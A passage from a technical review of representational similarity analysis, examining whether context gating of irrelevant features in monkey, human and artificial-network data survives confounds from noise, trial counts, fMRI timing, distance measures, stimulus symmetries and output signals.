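The first two rows show apparent suppression of irrelevant motion. The last two concern Langdon and Engel's evidence from errors. They predicted that an irrelevant feature would be less suppressed when the monkey makes a mistake, and tested this on trials where the two features called for opposite choices. The prediction held in both contexts for both monkeys (all p ≤ 0.0086).

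On those trials, however, an error is a saccade towards the side that the irrelevant feature favours. A leftover choice signal would therefore make the irrelevant feature look stronger on errors, even without a gate. The result supports suppression only if the motion and colour axes are free of choice signals.

Researchers could use correct trials in the existing recordings to check whether the axis contains a choice signal. If it does not, irrelevant motion should have about the same value whichever direction colour favours. In the example, irrelevant rightward motion has a value of 1.5 when colour also favours the right and 0.5 when colour favours the left.

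It is also uncertain why the monkeys made these errors. Langdon and Engel chose trials with conflicting features because errors on them are more likely to reflect a failure to apply the context. But Aoi and colleagues could decode the correct context on most error trials and concluded that confusion about the rule caused few mistakes. They attributed most of monkey A's errors to misperceiving the relevant feature and suspected that monkey F sometimes chose before seeing the dots. The two analyses do not strictly contradict each other, because a monkey can know the rule and still fail to suppress the irrelevant feature.

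Stimulating prefrontal cortex along the circuit's motion axis and the decoder's motion axis would be much stronger evidence. Langdon and Engel could do this only in artificial networks. In a monkey, it would require stimulating many neurons in a chosen pattern, with some cells more active and others less.

### Different mechanisms in different animals

Even a correct account of monkeys A and F might not apply to other animals. Pagan and colleagues show that the effect of context on a pulse of evidence can be split into parts. If Δ**i** and Δ**s** are the changes in the input and the selection vector between contexts, and **ī** and **s̄** are their averages over the two contexts, the difference in the pulse's effect on the decision is

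**s̄**·Δ**i** + Δ**s**·**ī**

The input term has two parts. A change in the input along the line where the decision accumulates affects the decision at once, while a change away from that line affects it only as the activity returns to the line. A circuit can combine these two input changes with a change in the selection vector in any proportion and still perform the task.

Rats that performed about equally well relied on different mechanisms. These neural differences were linked to a behavioural one: how context changed the weight rats gave to evidence that arrived early or late in a trial. Equal accuracy therefore does not imply the same geometry. One animal might compress the irrelevant input while another leaves it intact, and their average could describe neither. The monkey dataset has only two animals, and they differ in how they represent colour.

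The mechanism is also hard to identify within a single animal. According to *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, the framework of Pagan and colleagues implies that current recordings cannot distinguish a change in the selection vector from a change in the input. For example, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted two equally successful models to the monkey data.

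### The effect of training

The amount of compression may also depend on how far learning has progressed. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from monkeys as they learned a rule that depended on a combination of two features. Early in learning, prefrontal activity was high-dimensional, with neurons responding to seemingly random mixtures of features, but it later became low-dimensional and organised around the rule. The study shows that the geometry of prefrontal activity can change substantially while an animal learns a task, but it does not test context gating directly, because no cue switched the relevant feature from trial to trial.

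*Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* also reports that prefrontal activity in monkeys moves towards a minimal code during learning, with irrelevant stimuli suppressed. It attributes the suppression of stimuli that matter only at certain times to changes below the threshold for firing. An irrelevant input could then reach the neurons and alter their state without changing their firing rates. An RDM based on firing rates would show compression even though nothing had blocked the input upstream.

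Longer training does not explain why irrelevant features seem more intact in monkeys than in people. If learning tends to compress these features, heavily trained monkeys should show more compression. *Adapting non-invasive human recordings along multiple task-axes shows unfolding of spontaneous and over-trained choice* tested the effect of training directly, using magnetoencephalography with 22 people who judged either the colour or the motion of dots. Irrelevant features were present but weaker than relevant ones, in premotor cortex and across the whole brain. The pattern was the same after more than 20,000 training trials.

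## How noise, distance measure and stimulus choice alter the matrices

Irrelevant features look more intact in the monkey recordings than in the human scans, but part of that difference could come from the measurements. Noise, the distance formula and the choice of stimuli can all change an RDM while the neural code stays the same. Researchers can estimate the size of these effects by starting from a known geometry.

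### Noise lengthens distances

Suppose an analyst records P channels (neurons or voxels) and averages n trials per condition. On each trial, every channel carries independent noise with variance σ², so each average still contains noise with variance σ²/n. Subtracting one condition's average from another's adds the two variances, which gives 2σ²/n per channel. Squaring makes all of these errors positive, so they no longer cancel. Over all P channels, the expected squared distance is

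true squared distance + 2Pσ²/n

Take a feature whose levels are 4 apart when it is relevant and 1 apart when it is irrelevant. With 100 channels and a noise variance of 1, the square roots of the expected squared distances are:

| Trials per condition | Relevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant as a share of relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 40 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 53% |
| 10 | 6 | 4.6 | 76% |
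| 2 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 93% |

Equal noise therefore hides compression. Each human activity pattern in the tree experiment came from only about two trials, so equal noise may have masked some compression, but it can't explain why Flesch and colleagues found it. Noise levels also differ between brain areas, species and recording methods, which makes the amount of compression hard to compare across them.

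Correlations between RDMs are less sensitive to this problem. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) points out that adding the same bias to every distance doesn't change Pearson or rank correlations, because they don't depend on the mean distance. For Pearson correlation, this holds exactly only with squared distances. If the analyst takes the square root, the bias increases short distances more than long ones. With ten trials per condition, the irrelevant distance rises by 3.6 and the relevant one by 2. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016), in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, found the same uneven growth in simulated data. At high noise, all the distances in their matrices became nearly equal.

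### Unequal trial counts

If the number of trials differs between conditions, the bias becomes Pσ²(1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ), which can create false structure in the matrix. People and animals make more errors when the two features call for different responses, so an analysis of only correct trials has fewer trials for those conditions.

Suppose there are 20 correct trials for each condition in which the features agree and 5 for each in which they conflict. Even if all the true patterns are identical, noise will still make two agreeing conditions appear 3.2 apart and two conflicting ones 6.3 apart. An analyst could mistake this difference for a neural representation of conflict.

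In the eight-condition version of the tree task, the squared distances from this example are uncorrelated with the grid, orthogonal and parallel models. They correlate at −0.71 with the diagonal model, in which two conflicting trees lie close together. In a regression on all seven models, the diagonal model has a negative coefficient and both single-feature models have positive ones, although the data contain no features. The orthogonal model's coefficient is zero.

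If every level of one feature occurs with every level of the other, unequal counts within one context cannot make the irrelevant feature look smaller on average than the relevant one. Each condition belongs to as many pairs that differ in the relevant feature as pairs that differ in the irrelevant one, so the bias adds the same average amount to both features' squared distances.

Comparisons between contexts lack this protection. Suppose motion and colour both have a true separation of 4 in both contexts, but there are 20 trials per condition in the motion context and 8 in the colour context. The measured distances will be about 5.1 in the motion context and 6.4 in the colour context. The colour distance will therefore appear smaller when colour is irrelevant, and the motion distance will appear larger when motion is irrelevant.

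### Distances from independent repeats

A cross-validated distance removes the bias by never multiplying an error by itself. Let **δ** be the true difference between two patterns. One scanning run gives the estimate **δ** + **e**, and another gives **δ** + **f**, where **e** and **f** are independent errors. An ordinary squared distance from the first run contains **e**·**e**, which is positive whenever there is noise. The product of the two estimates is

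(**δ** + **e**)·(**δ** + **f**) = **δ**·**δ** + **δ**·**f** + **e**·**δ** + **e**·**f**

The last three terms average to zero, which leaves the true squared distance. The same holds when trial counts differ, as long as the errors in the two runs are independent.

In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) recommend a version that also accounts for the noise in each channel. With **S** as the noise covariance, it averages

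(**x**ₘᵢ − **x**ₘⱼ)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**x**ₙᵢ − **x**ₙⱼ)

over all pairs of different runs m and n. Individual estimates can be negative. When the true distance is zero, they fall evenly on both sides of it, so discarding the negative ones would bring the bias back.

Unbiased estimates vary more between experiments than ordinary estimates do. With M independent parts of the data, their variance is M/(M − 1) times as large, according to *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*. That is a factor of 2 with two parts and 1.2 with six. A ratio of two unbiased estimates can become very unstable if the denominator is near zero, so testing the difference between the relevant and irrelevant distances is safer. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016) derived the means and covariances needed for this test in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis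 distances*.

Flesch and colleagues used only distances between patterns from different scanning runs, but these still have the upward bias, because each pattern brings its own noise. If the distances are Euclidean, however, an analyst can recover the cross-validated ones without returning to the scans. Let i₁ be the pattern for condition i in run 1, and name the others in the same way. Then

d²(i₁, j₂) + d²(j₁, i₂) − d²(i₁, i₂) − d²(j₁, j₂)

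is exactly twice the cross-validated squared distance. The two subtracted terms compare each condition with itself across runs, so they measure the noise.

Cross-validation does not remove a response confound. A saccade signal that accompanies rightward motion in one half of the trials also accompanies it in the other half, so the signal contributes to **δ**.

### Structure from the timing of trials

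The calculations so far assume that errors in different conditions are independent. In functional MRI they often are not, because the blood response to one event typically lasts more than 12 seconds and overlaps with the response to the next. Analysts use regression to separate the overlapping responses, and the errors in the resulting estimates depend on which conditions tend to follow one another.

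Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, found a misleading pattern in scans from a decision task with 16 conditions, in which some conditions often preceded certain others. Activity in orbitofrontal cortex seemed to group the conditions into three categories that matched the structure of these transitions. But when they applied the same regression to random numbers, they obtained nearly the same similarity matrix. On average, the matrix from noise accounted for 84% of the variance between pairs of conditions in the real one.

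A case with two conditions shows where such structure comes from. Let r be the correlation between their predicted time courses, each scaled to unit length, and let the noise have variance σ² and no correlation over time. The errors in the regression's two estimates then have variance σ²/(1 − r²) and covariance −rσ²/(1 − r²). If the regression overestimates one response, it tends to underestimate the other. The bias in the squared distance is therefore 2σ²/(1 − r) per voxel. This bias doubles when r rises from 0 to 0.5, so conditions that often occur close together in time appear more dissimilar than they are.

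Averaging the raw signal six seconds after each event, without the regression, creates the opposite error, because each average includes part of the response to neighbouring events. Fluctuations that persist over time add further structure. Cai and colleagues applied their task's timing to scans of resting people who had not performed it, and again found a structured similarity matrix.

The tree experiment is fairly well protected from these problems because the gardens came in random order and the analysis compared patterns across runs. A study that presents each context in long blocks is more vulnerable. Trials from the same context are then also close in time, so slow drift in the signal could make the contexts appear separate.

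Comparing runs does not fully solve the problem if the analyst measures similarity by correlation. Independent errors cancel in the numerator of a correlation but still inflate the standard deviations in its denominator, so the patterns look less similar than they are. Cai and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that estimates the similarity structure directly from the scans, without first estimating a pattern for each condition. It greatly reduces the bias, though some remains when the signal is very weak.

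### From one set of conditions to others

Researchers usually test an RDM model by checking whether its fit is consistent across participants. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that fit equally well across 1,000 conditions, then tested them on a small random sample of those conditions. By chance, one model fitted the sample better, and because every simulated participant saw the same conditions, they all showed the same advantage. Adding participants made false positives more common. With 40 participants, tests that didn't account for the sampling of conditions produced false positives in 60% of cases, instead of the intended 5%.

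Schütt and colleagues correct this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much a result would vary in new experiments. Resampling participants alone gives a variance that includes measurement noise, and so does resampling conditions alone. Resampling both counts the noise three times. Their corrected estimate is

2(V_participants + V_conditions) − V_both

where each V is the variance from one of these procedures. The combination contains the noise once.

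The tree experiment doesn't need this correction for claims about its own grid of 50 conditions, because they cover every combination of leaf level, branch level and garden. Those claims need only a test across participants. A claim about irrelevant features in general rests on a sample of two features, and resampling the 50 conditions can't make up for that.

### Three ways to measure the same patterns

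Suppose a tree with sparse leaves and few branches evokes activity of (1, 2, 3) in three channels. Dense leaves change this to (2, 4, 6), and many branches change it to (3, 2, 1). The noise in the three channels is independent, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3.

| Change | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More leaves | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| More branches | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2 |

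Euclidean distance makes branches look like the weaker feature. Mahalanobis distance reverses the order because it measures each difference in units of noise. Correlation distance is one minus the correlation between two patterns, so it doesn't depend on a pattern's average activity or overall strength. With this measure, leaves seem to have no effect because they only double the activity.

Mahalanobis distance is usually the best choice for measuring how much information a linear decoder could read, because it rises with the decoder's accuracy if the noise is Gaussian and the same for all conditions. Schütt and colleagues found that scaling each channel by its noise always made models easier to tell apart. A gating study should use one noise estimate for both contexts, because otherwise a change in noise between contexts could look like a change in how the feature is represented.

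Problems also arise when an analyst uses different distance measures for the model and the brain. The model RDMs for the tree task contain Euclidean distances, but studies of brain activity often use correlation distance. Euclidean distance depends only on where patterns lie relative to one another, while correlation distance also depends on where they lie relative to zero, which the models do not specify.

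For example, suppose a region represents the five leaf levels at even intervals, from −2 to 2, along one axis, and has a constant activity pattern of strength 1 along a perpendicular axis. Both axes have zero mean across voxels. The Euclidean distance between neighbouring levels is always 1, but the correlation distance is 0.05 between levels −2 and −1 and 0.29 between −1 and 0. Correlation distance therefore makes an evenly spaced feature code look like a judgement code, with the outer levels very close together and a jump at the category boundary.

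The same mismatch can look like compression. Suppose two leaf levels lie at −1 and 1 in both gardens, but the constant pattern has strength 1 in the leaf garden and 3 in the branch garden. The correlation distance between the levels is 1 in the leaf garden and 0.2 in the branch garden, although the leaf signal is the same. Distances between branch levels would also look smaller in the branch garden, where branches are relevant, so checking both features would reveal the error.

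Voxels also distort the matrices because each one averages many neurons. If neighbouring neurons prefer different levels of a feature, averaging weakens that feature. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen simulated scans of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, by treating each voxel as a local average of its units. They tried to identify which of five layers had produced the data. In two of the five cases, the RDM of a wrong layer fitted best. When they included the averaging in their models, they identified all five layers correctly from 12 simulated participants.

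This averaging could exaggerate gating in human scans. In the earlier example, a population had one constant motion signal and another that disappeared when motion was irrelevant, and the irrelevant distance was 71% of the relevant one. Suppose separate groups of neurons carry the two signals. If the neurons carrying the constant signal are finely intermixed, so that averaging cuts it to a quarter, while those carrying the other signal form larger clusters and keep it at full strength, the irrelevant distance in the voxels falls to 24% of the relevant one. The recording method could therefore contribute to the difference between humans and monkeys.

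### One function, many matrices

Even a noiseless RDM computed from every unit in a network may not be enough to identify how the network works. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show this with four rectified linear units that respond to positions on a ring. The units' preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each unit's activity is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the unit's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

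The set of preferred directions can start at any angle φ. When φ is 0, the stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees each activate only one unit, and no two activate the same one. When φ is 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two units at about 0.71 and shares one of them with each neighbouring stimulus.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth describe the code with a similarity matrix, which contains the inner product of every pair of patterns. The entry for two neighbouring stimuli is sin φ · cos φ, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. The distances change accordingly:

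| Starting angle φ | Similarity of neighbours | Distance between neighbours | Distance between opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 22.5° | 0.35 | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |

All four stimuli are equally far apart at 0 degrees and form a square at 45 degrees. Yet a linear readout recovers every position on the ring perfectly at any starting angle, as long as its weights rotate with the preferred directions.

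Rotating the activity patterns would leave the RDM unchanged, but rotating the preferred directions can change it. Rectification makes different units switch on and off, so the patterns do not simply rotate in activity space. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the similarity matrix stays the same for all stimuli only if a rotation or reflection of the activity space links the two codes. For performance to stay the same, the change must instead be a symmetry of both the stimuli and the task. Noise does not break this equivalence if it depends on the stimulus only through the units' noise-free responses.

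Adding units usually weakens the effect. For tuning of this width, the similarity varies by (2/n)·tan(π/n) when the number of units, n, is a multiple of four, which gives 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But narrower tuning strengthens the effect, and training can leave a large network with few distinct units. In some networks with 15 units, training aligned the units along four directions. In others, a penalty on activity silenced all but four units. With continued training, the matrix could keep drifting while performance stayed stable.

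The effect also appeared in networks trained on images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of a handwritten character, and estimated each network's starting angle from its tuning. Among networks with 15 active units, the similarity of two images 25 degrees apart was strongly related to this angle (r = 0.76), while the reconstruction error was not (r = 0.03). The further apart two networks' starting angles were, the less their similarity matrices agreed (r = −0.91).

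A difference between two RDMs is therefore not enough to show that two networks work differently. Here, the matrix changed while both the function and the type of tuning stayed the same.

This argument does not extend directly to the tree task, because the task lacks the continuous symmetry of a ring. Rotating the plane of leaf and branch levels by 45 degrees would turn the rule "judge the leaves" into a rule about both features combined, which would change many correct answers. The task still has two symmetries. One swaps leaves with branches and swaps the gardens, and the other reverses both features and the response. Both map each relevant feature to a relevant feature, so neither changes the average compression across the two gardens. The symmetry result is therefore no reason to dismiss compression in this task.

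The choice of stimuli would matter in a task where people reproduce the exact hue or direction of a stimulus, since both lie on a ring. If the units' preferred hues shifted by 45 degrees between contexts, the distance between neighbouring hues in the four-unit example could fall from 1.41 to 1 when hue became irrelevant, without any loss of information. Testing many hues, or including opposite ones, would show that the shrinkage did not apply to all pairs of hues.

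### One matrix, many mechanisms

Networks that use different features can also produce similar RDMs. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained an image-recognition network on ordinary photographs from ten categories. They trained other copies of the network on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position revealed the category. These copies learned to rely on the pixel, and their accuracy fell almost to chance without it.

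The pixel's positions determined how similar the two networks' RDMs were. When categories that were far apart in the ordinary network's activity also had pixels far apart in the image, the RDMs matched almost as well as those of two ordinary networks. The match was much weaker when the pixel positions did not follow these distances, although the copies relied on the pixel just as heavily.

Dujmović and colleagues repeated the test with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in object recognition. A network that relied on a small added patch matched the recordings as well as one trained normally, as long as the patch positions followed the distances in the monkey data.

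In the tree task, dense leaves might also make a picture greener or darker. A region that responded to overall colour could then appear to represent leaves. This could mislead a researcher about which feature the region represents, but it could not produce compression, because the pictures are the same in both gardens. A confound can look like gating only if it changes with context, as the saccade signal does in the monkey task.

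### Small distances and readable information

A feature can contribute very little to an RDM and still be easy to decode. Suppose the levels of the relevant feature are 10 apart, those of the irrelevant feature are 1 apart, and the noise along each axis has a standard deviation of 0.1. With two levels per feature, the squared distances correlate above 0.999 with a model of the relevant feature alone. Yet a decoder with its threshold halfway between the irrelevant levels errs less than once in a million trials.

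Networks can develop this kind of imbalance even between features that they use equally. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that classified its inputs by two features. A weighted sum of the inputs could determine the easy feature, while the hard one required a complicated nonlinear function. The network classified new examples perfectly on both, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

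The RDM of such a network looks very similar to that of a network trained only on the easy feature and very different from that of a network trained only on the hard feature. Hermann and Lampinen reported this pattern in 2020, in *What shapes feature representations?*. Networks trained only on hard features may not even resemble one another, because there are several ways to compute a nonlinear function and each gives a different geometry.

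Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Features that a network learns first tend to take up more variance, and training on the hard feature first narrows the gap. Someone comparing two features within one context could therefore mistake an early-learned feature for an amplified one, or a late-learned feature for a suppressed one. Comparing each feature with itself across contexts avoids this mistake.

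Variance still affects how a network behaves. Lampinen and colleagues note that it affects how large a disturbance must be to change the output. If a later stage adds its own noise, a faint irrelevant signal will also interfere less than a strong one. Compression can therefore help a circuit without removing any information.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain mathematically how geometry and decoding are related. Let **z** list the value that a decoder should report for each condition. The best linear decoder for one population produces the outputs **K**ₓ**z**, and the best decoder for another produces **K**ᵧ**z**, where each **K** depends on the population's activity and on a penalty that limits the decoder. The agreement between their outputs is

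**z**ᵀ**K**ₓ**K**ᵧ**z**

Averaging this over many unrelated choices of **z** and normalising the result gives several common measures of similarity. If the decoders have a penalty on large weights, the average is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two similarity matrices and in which faint signals count for little. If the penalty is on large outputs, the average corresponds to canonical correlation analysis (CCA), in which faint and strong signals count equally.

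Linear CKA gives a similarity of 0.71 between the population in the example above, whose features are 10 and 1 apart, and one that represents both features equally. This value reflects the compression. CCA gives 1 because, without noise, a linear decoder can recover both features from either population.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if they contain the same information about the input, whatever their geometry. By that definition, compressing a feature does not affect similarity unless information is lost, either to noise or because the feature is removed completely. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) compares decoders' decisions on individual stimuli, so its measure is specific to one task.

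For context gating, the natural choice of **z** is the irrelevant feature. An analyst can train a decoder on it in the context where it is irrelevant, as Bhandari and colleagues did, and report the decoder's accuracy alongside the distances. High accuracy with a small distance would indicate that the feature is compressed but still available to later stages.

Because so many factors affect an RDM, researchers need to test the whole analysis on data with a known origin. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) calls model recovery the gold standard for this. A researcher simulates data from each candidate model and checks how often the analysis selects the model that generated the data. For the monkey task, the candidates should include a gated population and a late-selection population with a saccade signal, both simulated with the experiment's trial counts and realistic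 noise. If the analysis often selects the orthogonal model for the late-selection population, that model's good fit to the recordings is weak evidence for gating.

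## Evidence from trained artificial networks

Researchers can trace the origin of a trained network's activity more fully than that of any brain recording, because they can read every unit exactly, inspect the weights that drive it and switch it off to measure the effect on performance. Flesch and colleagues did all of this in their 2022 study. Their simulations are good evidence that context gating can produce the orthogonal geometry, but it is less certain that this geometry implies gating in other networks.

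### Rich and lazy networks on one task

The networks received images of a blurred spot instead of trees. The spot could appear at five horizontal and five vertical positions, and only its horizontal or its vertical position mattered in each context. Each network received 25 pixel values and two context inputs, with only one context input on at a time. These inputs fed 100 rectified linear hidden units, which fed a single linear output. Training adjusted the weights until the output matched a reward from −2 to 2 that depended on the spot's position along the relevant dimension.

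Flesch and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights into the hidden layer from 0.01 to 3 and trained 30 networks at each setting:

| | Initial scale 0.01 (rich) | Initial scale 3 (lazy) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting model RDM | Orthogonal | Grid |
| Principal components that hold 95% of the variance | 6 | 9 |
| Components needed for full accuracy | 3 | 8 |
| Speed of learning | Slower | Up to ten times faster |

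The orthogonal model fitted rich networks better than lazy ones (t = 20.3), and the grid model fitted lazy networks better than rich ones (t = 29.0). Irrelevant positions were also more compressed in rich networks (t = 49.8). These t-values are large partly because the runs differ only in their random starting weights and training samples. They therefore show that the result is reliable, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

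The rich solution does not depend only on the starting scale of the weights. When Flesch and colleagues penalised large weights, networks that started in the lazy regime ended up with the rich solution. Changing the learning rate did not remove the difference between the regimes.

### How opposed context weights remove a feature

In rich networks, the two context inputs tended to have opposite effects on a hidden unit, with one exciting it and the other inhibiting it. Four hidden units are enough to show why this matters. Let x and y be the two positions, each −1 or 1, with x relevant in context A and y relevant in context B. Each context input adds 1 to the units it excites and subtracts 1 from those it inhibits:

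| Unit | Total input in context A | Total input in context B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + x | −1 + x |
| 2 | 1 − x | −1 − x |
| 3 | −1 + y | 1 + y |
| 4 | −1 − y | 1 − y |

In context A, the input to units 3 and 4 is never above zero, so they stay inactive. Units 1 and 2 pass x on. The activity is (2, 0, 0, 0) when x is 1 and (0, 2, 0, 0) when x is −1, whatever the value of y. In context B, units 3 and 4 carry y in the same way. The levels of the relevant feature are therefore 2.8 apart, and those of the irrelevant feature are 0 apart. The output gives the right answer in both contexts by adding units 1 and 3, subtracting units 2 and 4, and halving the result.

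The irrelevant feature is still present in the units' total inputs, where its levels are also 2.8 apart. Comparing an RDM of the inputs with an RDM of the outputs therefore shows that the gate is at the rectifier. Recordings of firing rates do not allow this comparison.

Gradient descent can produce this arrangement because it changes a rectified unit's incoming weights only on trials when the unit is active. A unit that is active mainly in context A learns mainly from trials where x predicts the reward and y does not. In the simulations, units that started with strong input of the same sign from both contexts never specialised.

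A gate also increases the distance between contexts, because each context activates different units. In the four-unit example, the squared distances correlate 0.94 with the orthogonal model. If the context weights were ±2 instead of ±1, the gate would remove the irrelevant feature just as completely, but the correlation would fall to 0.44, because the model fixes the distance between contexts at 1. A mediocre fit to the orthogonal model is therefore weak evidence against gating, unless the regression includes a predictor for context alone.

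### Switching the units off

In rich networks, up to about 60% of the hidden units responded in only one context. Accuracy fell to about 70% when Flesch and colleagues silenced these task-specific units, but did not change when they silenced the units that responded in both contexts.

The remaining accuracy of 70% came from the units that responded in both contexts, which followed the diagonal rule. That rule gives the right answer about 70% of the time. As expected, silencing the task-specific units caused errors where the two positions called for different responses, but not where they called for the same one. Silencing the units for one context harmed performance only in that context.

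The two groups differed in size, so the larger loss could have come from removing more units. The pattern of errors makes that unlikely, because a general loss of capacity should not spare one context or one type of trial. In lazy networks, it made little difference which group Flesch and colleagues removed.

A network can also separate tasks without specialised units. Johnston and Fusi found in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* that single units specialised only when the network started from a particular geometry. From other starting points, the specialisation could exist only at the population level. A search for gated units can therefore miss a separation that an RDM detects.

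### Deeper networks and tasks learned in sequence

Flesch and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a type used for image recognition, on the original tree pictures with their coloured frames. It had five convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. With rich training, the geometry was grid-like in the early layers, orthogonal in the intermediate layers and parallel in the deep layers. With lazy training, no hidden layer had a task-specific geometry.

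Early layers represent the picture, a gate then removes the irrelevant feature, and the last layers combine the two relevant features into a single answer. Because the geometry changes across layers, the result depends on which layer an analyst samples.

Another simulation suggests that the last step needs its own layer. Flesch and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the difference between the hidden layer's RDM and a chosen target RDM. They found no settings that made a network with one hidden layer solve the task with a parallel geometry, but a network with two hidden layers could. This is probably because gating leaves the two relevant features on different units, so only a later layer can add them on a shared axis.

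These networks were trained on both contexts in random order. The people in the tree experiment learned one garden and then the other, and a standard network trained that way forgets the first task. In their Hebbian follow-up, Flesch and colleagues first prevented this forgetting by setting the context weights by hand. Half the hidden units received +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, and the other half received the opposite. Ordinary training on one task after the other then produced orthogonal representations with compressed irrelevant features, and the cause of this geometry is certain because the researchers built in the gate.

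They then replaced the hand-set weights with learned ones. After each ordinary training step, the network applied Oja's rule, a form of Hebbian learning. The rule strengthens connections between units that are active together and keeps the weights from growing without limit. When the inputs are centred on zero, it moves a unit's weights towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. In this task, that direction was the difference between the two context inputs, so the context weights acquired opposite signs.

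The follow-up also included "sluggish" context inputs, which mix the current context signal with earlier ones:

signal used now = (1 − α) · current signal + α · signal used on the previous trial

With a large α and contexts in random order, the network could no longer reliably identify the current context. The diagonal model fitted its hidden layer best, and 99.4% of hidden units responded regardless of task. After blocked training, the orthogonal model fitted best and 41.3% of the units were task-specific. The same architecture can therefore develop different geometries depending on the order of its training trials.

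The Hebbian rule is fragile. The network forgot more as the training blocks grew longer, and the learning rates for the two kinds of update had to be carefully balanced. When the tree pictures replaced the spots, context was no longer the largest source of variation, and the rule worked reliably only on the context weights. These limits concern how a brain or network might acquire a gate, so they do not weaken the evidence that a gate, once present, produces the orthogonal geometry.

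### What complete recording removes

A network without internal randomness always produces the same activity for the same input. Its activity data also avoid several problems that affect brain data, including measurement noise, overlapping blood responses and voxels that average over many neurons.

When each condition contains many inputs, the choice of inputs introduces a different form of noise. For example, a language model may receive the same condition in dozens of wordings, and an average over 15 of them depends on which 15 the analyst chose. This variation inflates distances just as trial noise does, so cross-validated distances remain useful.

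Some problems with RDMs do not come from measurement. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth showed that a symmetry of the task can change an RDM while performance stays the same. Because a correct answer depends on the relevant feature, the network's answer can also contaminate the distances, as the judgement may have done in the tree experiment.

### An output signal in an ungated layer

Suppose a hidden layer encodes x and y at strength 1 in both contexts, with no gating, and also encodes the network's answer at strength 3 on a perpendicular axis. Two levels of the relevant feature are then 6.3 apart, and two levels of the irrelevant feature are 2 apart. These are the same distances as in the monkey example, where the saccade signal also had strength 3.

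Whether a comparison of model RDMs reveals this false compression depends on the axis of the answer. The answer may use the same axis in both contexts, or each context may have its own. Because squared distances add across perpendicular axes, the result within each context is the same either way. The two cases differ only between contexts:

| Pair of conditions | Shared answer axis | Separate answer axes |
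|---|---|---|
| Same context, only the relevant feature differs | 40 | 40 |
| Same context, only the irrelevant feature differs | 4 | 4 |
| Same context, both features differ | 44 | 44 |
| Different contexts, same answer | Grid distance | Grid distance + 18 |
| Different contexts, different answers | Grid distance + 36 | Grid distance + 18 |

Apart from a constant for the gap between contexts, the shared axis gives the grid model plus nine times the parallel model. Separate axes give the grid model plus nine times the orthogonal model. Fitting the three predictors that Flesch and colleagues used for their networks to these squared distances gives the following standardised coefficients:

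| Case | Grid | Orthogonal | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared answer axis | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Separate answer axes | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0 |

The parallel model therefore reveals a shared answer signal, but separate answer signals look exactly like partial gating, in which some units carry both features and others carry only the relevant one. A compression index is misleading in both cases because it depends mainly on distances within each context.

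This is unlikely to explain the orthogonal geometry in the one-layer networks. The parallel model fitted them far worse than the other two, which counts against a shared answer signal. Separate answer signals would themselves result from selection, since they would follow x in context A and y in context B. In a network with one hidden layer and no feedback, that selection must have happened in the hidden layer.

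The danger is greater in networks that carry results forward alongside their inputs. A recurrent network can select the relevant feature late and then feed its developing decision back into the units that represent the stimulus. Transformer language models keep a running vector at each word position, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its results to this vector without necessarily erasing what was there, so the vector can contain both an intact irrelevant feature and a finished answer.

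### The same function with different geometries

The amount of compression is not fixed by what a network computes. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks, in which the input weights **W**₁ produce the hidden activity and the readout weights **W**₂ produce the output. For any invertible matrix **Q**, replacing **W**₁ with **QW**₁ and **W**₂ with **W**₂**Q**⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged:

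**W**₂**Q**⁻¹ · **QW**₁ = **W**₂**W**₁

The hidden patterns change from **h** to **Qh**, and the distances between them change too unless **Q** is a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom this leaves by giving a network hidden activity in the shape of an elephant without changing what it computed.

A linear network cannot solve a context-dependent task, because the task requires a feature's effect to depend on the context. But rectified networks, like linear ones, can differ in their hidden activity and still produce the same output. For example, multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number rescales the unit's activity without changing the network's output. Braun and colleagues also reshaped the hidden activity of a 1,024-unit rectified network trained on handwritten digits without changing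 its predicted label for any training image.

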